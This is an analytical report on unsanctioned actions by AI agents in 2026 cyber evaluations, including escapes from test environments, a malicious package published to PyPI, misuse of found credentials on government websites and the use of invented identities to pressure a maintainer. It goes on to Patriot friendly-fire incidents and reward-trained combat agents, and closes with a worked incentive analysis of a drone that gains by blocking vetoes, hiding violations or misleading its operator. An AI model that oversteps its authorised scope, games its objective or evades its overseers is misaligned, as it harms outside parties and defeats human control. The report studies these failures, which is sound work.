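Both sets of results could be right, because a model may respect its limits more often in everyday coding and still go further than its predecessor when the task is to break into something. Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap, since the percentages count only completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. However, AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate.

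### Agents on the open internet

By the time AISI published the Astra result, other agents had already reached real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets that is part of many software supply chains. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI traced the models' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. It also found evidence that it may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour in training. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The intrusion looks like specification gaming aimed at a good evaluation result, although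 the operators also failed to contain the models.

The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases, covering six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

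In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had not been looking for that company. The package was new and had no established users, so a corrupted update to a popular package would reach far more systems.

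Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing such a package on the real internet was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.

Anthropic first described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on false information about their surroundings. It changed its mind in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a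 real system.

Anthropic now blames two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a better example of misread scope. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the remaining case, an internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of roughly 481 million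 transcripts found nothing else as severe.

AISI had a similar accident in July. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

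AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to catch misbehaviour during a run. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the task. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the lack of filters.

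Poor confinement explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they tried to deceive them. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some agents exceeded the scope even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the agents' persistent attempts to complete the task. This is another case of specification gaming, made easier by gaps in the instructions.

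### US government websites

OpenAI made the next disclosure on 25 September 2026, when it said that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. As far as the published accounts show, this did not involve a hacking exercise. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that agents used login credentials they had found online to collect data from the Census Bureau's site. Agents also copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission to an online forum. OpenAI confirmed both incidents and said that neither was a breach.

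The research firm Transluce says that OpenAI agents also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, connects the discovery of access keys with the Education Department rather than the Census Bureau, which it does not mention.

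OpenAI told reporters that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research and that its models often use government sites as authoritative sources, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. If so, the agents' permission to look up public information did not obviously extend to using other people's credentials. This behavior is closer to exceeding or misreading the scope of a task than to gaming a score, although the accounts don't describe the agents' instructions or rewards in enough detail to be sure. Supervision was weak in either case, since OpenAI did not learn until August that one of its agents had entered an Australian health-statistics site in June and accessed non-public files.

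### Defence networks and enemy attacks

No public source appears to show that any of these agents reached a defence network or contractor, and the US agencies in the September disclosures are all civilian. Such access can't be ruled out, because Anthropic has not named the organisations its models entered and has described only one of the 15 systems that ran the package. OpenAI's review was still under way in September. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally.

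When an enemy attacks a supplier, a person or government intends the harm and usually has a victim in mind. OpenAI separates this from misalignment in its plans for Astra, which cover both malicious people using the model and the model acting without authorisation. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced the model's limited release. They did not use it for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), and the OECD summary traces their access to a contractor. Better alignment would not have prevented this failure of access control.

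Malicious code in a package can look much the same whether a foreign intelligence service or a stray agent put it there, so a victim may not be able to tell at first which was responsible. A defence ministry that guesses wrong could blame another state for a laboratory's accident. Stray agents can also leave openings for real enemies. In AISI's July runs, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Axios describes another OpenAI model that gained administrator access using material earlier agents had left, which a hostile intruder might also have found.

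Clearer instructions may restrain an AI agent but will not deter an intelligence service. Checking outside code before installing it helps protect against both.

### Test conditions and ordinary use

AISI and the laboratories warn against overinterpreting the tests, because they had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users and told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It found that the cyber classifiers on a released model would have blocked all three main cases. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions.

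These are good reasons not to treat 29.2 per cent as the chance that Astra will attack a supplier during office work. But the government-website incidents weaken the claim that agents exceed their scope only in hacking exercises. The problem also persists in newer models. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Axios reports in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that AISI found every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions.

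The argument from ordinary use is even weaker for armed forces. A military cyber unit may want a model that attacks networks on command, which would give it a reason to remove the filters that block such attacks. The unit's work would resemble AISI's tests more than office work. An agent that misread the scope of its mission could attack a neutral country's hospital or a supplier that its own side depends on.

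Newer models could also do more damage if they strayed from their instructions. AISI built a hardened simulation of a company network without planting a way in, and GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test measured capability rather than alignment, since the models did what AISI had asked. The simulated company also had no security team to respond, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI ran this test with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so the router error did not expose anyone outside.

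## Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, whereas the AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 had learned their behaviour from training. Official investigators could examine the Patriot's rules after the shootdowns.

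### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has one ground radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. A battalion usually has six batteries, which take direction from a command post called the Information Coordination Center. The radar sends out pulses, and objects in the sky reflect some of them. The computer uses a series of reflections to build a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction.

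The computer then classified the track. In 2003 it identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either, so the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that a track is hostile.

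The next step depended on the mode the crew had set. In semi-automatic mode, the system launched only with an operator's permission, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. In either mode, the operator could abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the 1970s designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began studying the Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the US Army's work on crew vigilance. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where the computer is considerably more likely to misclassify a track. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

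The crew's screen showed a symbol that already reflected the computer's classification. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, described crews wondering whether targets were real. According to his account in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), some of the incoming missiles shown on their screens did not exist and others were American aircraft.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF board of inquiry's findings, reports that the pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a track coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.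 They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The track now met every criterion, so they fired, and the missile killed both crew members instantly.

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A descending Tornado fit them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

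The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board held that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might well have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 replies too.

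The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Without a wider picture of the airspace, they had little information beyond the symbol on their display and the lack of a reply to their identification signal. The planners who set the Tornado's route home had not taken account of where the Patriots were or where they could fire.

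The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting was also hard because the track appeared to be a missile aimed at them.

The US investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its crew. The British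 account is more convincing, since a transponder failure alone should not get an aircraft shot down by its own side.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported it as an Iraqi missile. The command centre labelled the track a missile too. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed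 Navy Jet* (2004) reported this official version.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the tactical director at the battalion said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Electromagnetic interference had created the track, and there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

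*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains how such a track could arise. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a ghost track, the path of a ballistic missile that was not there. If that happened near Karbala, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had created the false track together.

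The accounts also differ on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not describe the violations. Central Command, which ran the war, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

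### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the main phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements because it includes one in which a US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery with a missile after the battery's radar locked on to him. Nobody died in that incident and the Patriot did not fire, so two in 11 is the better figure for the weapon's own mistakes.

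The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is a very low rate for some 41,000 coalition sorties, about one in 20,000, but a high number relative to nine real targets.

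Suppose the system operated under the same rules in a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties. If it intercepted every missile and misidentified friendly aircraft at the same rate as in Iraq, it would make 900 correct shots and, on average, 0.2 wrong ones. That is one wrong shot for every 4,500 correct ones, compared with two for every nine in Iraq. The Defense Science Board similarly found that the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

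The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane because the Iraqi air force was grounded. That is true, but both crews believed they were shooting at a missile, so an order to leave aircraft alone would not have stopped them.

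The Defense Science Board also found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it. Other air-defence systems did not routinely share what they detected with the Patriots. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

### Crews trained to trust the system

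In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley traces this to overconfidence after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot first engaged ballistic missiles in combat. The Army then cut operator training and the experience level of crews. The remaining training relied on rote drills, which prepared operators to follow a procedure but not to question a classification.

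Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything". He describes automation bias made worse by boredom. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked him how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do so reliably. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even though a person sits at the controls.

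*Machine Failing* holds the crews less responsible, arguing that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the computer. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The study blames a development process in which soldiers try out a system only when it is too late to redesign it.

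That explains well why the faults survived, but it probably understates what a better-trained crew could have done for the Tornado. Holding fire a little longer would probably have saved the aircraft, even if the crew had not worked out what the track was.

### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot's worst failure of the 1991 war was a failure to fire. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the air base there never engaged it. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an error in how the computer handled time.

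Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where to look next. It ignored everything outside that area. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert that count for the calculation. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew the longer the system ran.

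| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, the radar would search the wrong area and miss its target. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had known for two weeks from Israeli data that the system lost some accuracy, but assumed that its own crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. On 21 February it warned them about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

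The computer at Dhahran malfunctioned by failing to carry out the calculation its designers intended, and a patch fixed it. A similar patch would not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the computer applied its criteria as written.

### Misalignment or misidentification

The case for calling the 2003 shootdowns misalignment is that Patriot's classification criteria were only a proxy for whether a track was an enemy missile. The system applied them as designed and killed people it was supposed to help protect. The default towards firing also treated missing a missile as a worse mistake than hitting a friendly aircraft, which made more sense for a mass missile attack than for Iraq.

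The Patriot system fired on the Tornado because it could not tell an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. A system that competently pursued even its narrow aim of destroying such missiles would have spared the aircraft. By CNAS's test of whether greater capability would help, this was a reliability failure, since a better classifier or a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. CNAS also lists the failures of 1991 and 2003 as reliability problems.

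The F/A-18 is harder to classify. If Hawley is right about the order, the director meant only to ready the launchers, but the system fired. A human gun crew told to get ready would have waited for the order to fire. In automatic mode, the Patriot needed no separate order once a launcher was ready. Still, anyone who remembered that the system was in automatic mode could have predicted the launch. Clearer displays and better training would have addressed that confusion without changing what the system was built to do. Better IFF might not have helped here, since a ghost track has no transponder to answer a query.

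Poor identification and poor training therefore explain the deaths better than misalignment does. The broad criteria and the automatic default resemble the gaps in written objectives that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, but people wrote these rules, could read them, and had seen them fail in tests.

### After 2003

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every launch now needed the Air Force's specific approval, but a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. Hawley says this in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. It did not fire again in the main campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

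The Army later added more oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. It put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the RAF board's findings called for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that this work was under way.

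The limited evidence on results is not very encouraging. Hawley reports that the Army had not substantially lengthened training by 2017 and still moved operators on before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

Other air defences have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) does not name the weapon,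 so the incident cannot be used to judge whether the Patriot reforms worked.

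## Combat agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an air-combat agent to fly by trial and error, without hand-written criteria like the Patriot's. The designers choose a score and a simulator, and the agent keeps whatever behavior raises the score.

### State, action and reward

Lockheed Martin built one of the agents for a Pentagon dogfighting contest in 2020, and its engineers described it in unusual detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). The agent received the state of the fight 50 times per simulated second, as numbers such as each aircraft's position, speed and orientation, and how much more damage it could take. It responded with an action, a setting for the throttle and the three sets of control surfaces that steer an F-16. The simulator then returned a reward. Training adjusted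 the agent's policy, the neural network that turns states into actions, so that actions leading to more reward became more likely.

In the contest, reward came from damage. The simulated gun hit anything inside a two-degree cone ahead of the nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

An agent did 1 unit of damage per second at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and none at 3,000. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

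An agent that starts by flying at random almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it has nothing to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for things that pilots consider useful along the way. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour. Their team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the contest's simulator, trained its own agents on tasks that started easy and gradually became harder, and against earlier copies of the same agent.

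Lockheed trained three policies, plus a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get behind the opponent. The published formula gives it a position reward of about +1 when it is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when the two aircraft meet nose to nose, the same as when the opponent is on its tail. The rewards for the other two policies, the "shooters", had no such term. Pointing at the opponent scored the same from the front as from behind, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

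Training usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones, which also affects how an agent fights. Lockheed multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, of the same reward now. A policy trained this way has little reason to spend half a minute manoeuvring for a safer shot unless it receives shaped rewards along the way. The network that chose among the policies took fewer steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away kept 37 per cent of its value.

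Accounts of how much practice these agents needed vary widely. According to the newsletter item *AI Versus Ace*, the contest's winner had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat. Those figures are inconsistent, because 4 billion fights of one second each would last 127 years. The number probably counts control adjustments, since the winning agent made about ten a second, and 4 billion at that rate take 12.7 years. One of Lockheed's training runs involved tens of thousands of fights, and some of the company's policies took up to a month to train.

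### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme meant to build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams each had less than a year to train an agent. Their agents competed against the laboratory's agents and then against one another, and in August 2020 the champion competed against a human pilot.

Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent then won all five fights against an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Banger did not fire a single shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's method.

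Heron's agent usually turned straight at its opponent, fired, and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules normally forbid pilots to face off like this or to come within 500 feet of each other. The rules prevent accidents, but they are also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris.

The simulated gun did no damage inside 500 feet, so the agents gained nothing by going closer, but they don't seem to have lost anything either. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty in the contest for a near miss. Lockheed's own rewards penalized closeness only in chases from behind, where the penalty discouraged overshooting. Heron may have designed its rewards differently, but its agent behaved as though near misses carried no penalty.

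This is arguably a mild case of specification gaming. DARPA wanted agents that pilots would trust to fly beside them, but the score did not penalise near misses, which those pilots care about. Adding such a penalty would probably have been enough to change the behaviour. However, DARPA seems not to have asked the teams to follow peacetime training rules, and an air force might reasonably accept more collision risk for an uncrewed aircraft.

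The simulator also gave the agents the exact position and movement of both aircraft, without sensor errors, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in actual combat. Banger's display was supposed to give him matching information, but he had to read it. Accurate positions matter a great deal in head-on attacks, where the opponent can shoot back and the better shot wins. At 3,000 feet, a two-degree cone is about 105 feet across, so a radar that misplaced the opponent by 60 feet could spoil the shot.

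In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called the contest a "limited environment". Verdict reported that he also said the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact". Winning by exploiting an error in the simulator would be a much more serious case of specification gaming than flying too close.

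Some of the contest's other failures had simpler explanations. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, which looks like a lack of skill, since hitting the ground loses the fight. Lockheed's agent sometimes lost fights it would otherwise have won when engineers ran it on a different type of graphics processor. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because they rounded numbers differently, and the error grew with every step. The team dealt with this malfunction by training the agent on truncated numbers.

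### Live flights on the X-62A

DARPA moved from the simulator to the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Four organisations flew their agents on it, starting in December 2022. A safety pilot was aboard to take over if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). The first dogfights against human-piloted F-16s followed in autumn 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

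The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Edwards Air Force Base says they progressed cautiously from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, the aircraft were just over a second from collision. That distance was still 20 times the separation in the closest simulated passes by Heron's agent.

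The agents had to follow the same collision-avoidance and combat training rules as human pilots. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the agents did not violate the training rules. The pilots aboard could switch the agent off but never needed to. The X-62A's safety trip system let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

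The flights are good evidence that learned agents can follow written safety rules in a real aircraft. They provide less evidence of how well the agents fight. Officials would not tell Breaking Defense who won, so outsiders can't know whether the advantage in the simulator carried over to real aircraft.

The tests also left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that X-62A testing does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand drones to fly alongside its fighters, and these drones will have to deal with all three. Two follow-on programmes address part of what was missing. AIR studies combat between several agents with incomplete information, and VENOM uses F-16s in their operational configuration as test aircraft.

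A designer can put a safety rule in the agent's reward or in a filter outside the agent. A penalty in the reward discourages the agent from breaking the rule, but the agent may still break it if the gain outweighs the penalty. A filter can change the agent's commands before they reach the aircraft, whatever the agent has learned. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

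Their filter needs a model of the aircraft, a limit expressed as a number, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and records the smallest margin by which the aircraft would stay within the limit. Suppose the floor is 1,000 feet and an aircraft in a steep dive needs 1,500 feet to pull out. If it started to pull out at 3,000 feet, it would bottom out at 1,500, leaving a margin of 500 feet. At 2,500 feet the margin is zero and the pull-out has to start. The filter blends the agent's command with the backup command before that point, giving more weight to the backup as the margin shrinks, rather than switching to the backup all at once when the margin reaches zero.

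In 14 tests over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and the area they could fly in. The filter kept the aircraft within the limits every time. These tests used human pilots, although the filter's designers intend it for AI as well. The method also works only for rules that an engineer can state as a calculation, such as an altitude floor. A rule against firing on a crew that is trying to surrender is hard to state this way. An agent that has learned to attack the wrong targets could do so without breaking any flight limit.

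### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reproduces the society's original summary. In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who kept refusing to approve strikes. When it lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

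The story was false, but it spread around the world within days. In a notice added on 2 June, the society said Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* kept its headline but added the correction.

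The episode is therefore not evidence about any real system. Neither are the scenarios that Colijn and Podar use to illustrate similar dangers in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). In one of them, a weapon rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks. They conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons, which is a strong conclusion to base on invented cases. But the incentive in Hamilton's story is real enough to work out on paper.

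### When ignoring a veto pays

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for a strike that its operator vetoes. If it strikes despite a veto, there is a chance p that someone detects the violation, and it then pays a penalty P but keeps the 10 points. Its expected gain from ignoring the veto is

10 − (p × P)

Ignoring the veto increases the agent's expected reward unless the penalty, P, is greater than 10 ÷ p, where p is the chance of detection. The penalty must exceed 10 points if detection is certain, 20 if the chance is one half, and 100 if it is one in ten.

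A penalty also gives the drone a reason to avoid detection. With a penalty of 25 points and a 50% chance of detection, ignoring a veto loses the drone 2.5 points on average. If it can cut that chance to 10%, perhaps by turning off its camera feed before it fires, it gains 7.5 points on average. The designer has to base the penalty on the chance of detection after the drone has learned to hide, which is hard to know in advance.

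Penalising one act doesn't remove the incentive behind it. If there are ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes four, an obedient drone earns 60 points, while one that stops the vetoes from arriving can earn 100. A 1,000-point penalty for killing the operator outweighs the gain from that method, but the drone can still gain the extra 40 points by destroying the communications tower, jamming its own receiver, or firing before the operator has time to answer. Designers can penalise those acts too, but only if they anticipate them.

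The story also depends on the drone being allowed to fire when the operator doesn't respond. If every strike required explicit approval, a drone whose operator was dead would earn no reward. This is a strong argument for requiring approval rather than allowing vetoes. But the drone would then gain by getting approvals it should not have, for example by showing the operator misleading images. OpenAI's robot arm deceived its judges in roughly this way, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack.

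An agent that learns purely by trial and error could discover this strategy only if the simulation included an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and the drone hit one by chance and scored better afterwards. The AlphaDogfight simulator had no such operator or tower. A system that can plan using general knowledge, as language models can, might work out the strategy without first hitting one by chance.

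Another approach is to give the drone 10 points for a vetoed strike too. It then gains nothing by preventing vetoes, so it has no reason to attack the operator or the tower. But a veto may now be worth more than a strike. If each strike carries a one-in-ten risk of losing the drone, with a 20-point penalty for the loss, a completed strike is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points on average, while a vetoed one carries no risk and is worth the full 10. The drone would score highest by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as schools, and it would stop looking for missile sites.

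Giving the drone 8 points for a veto removes this incentive, provided the designer has estimated the risk correctly. Alignment researchers call the general idea utility indifference. Its weakness is that an indifferent drone also has no reason to keep the veto working. If the radio failed, the drone would gain nothing by repairing it or by waiting for the link to return.

### Stalled boats and jammed drones

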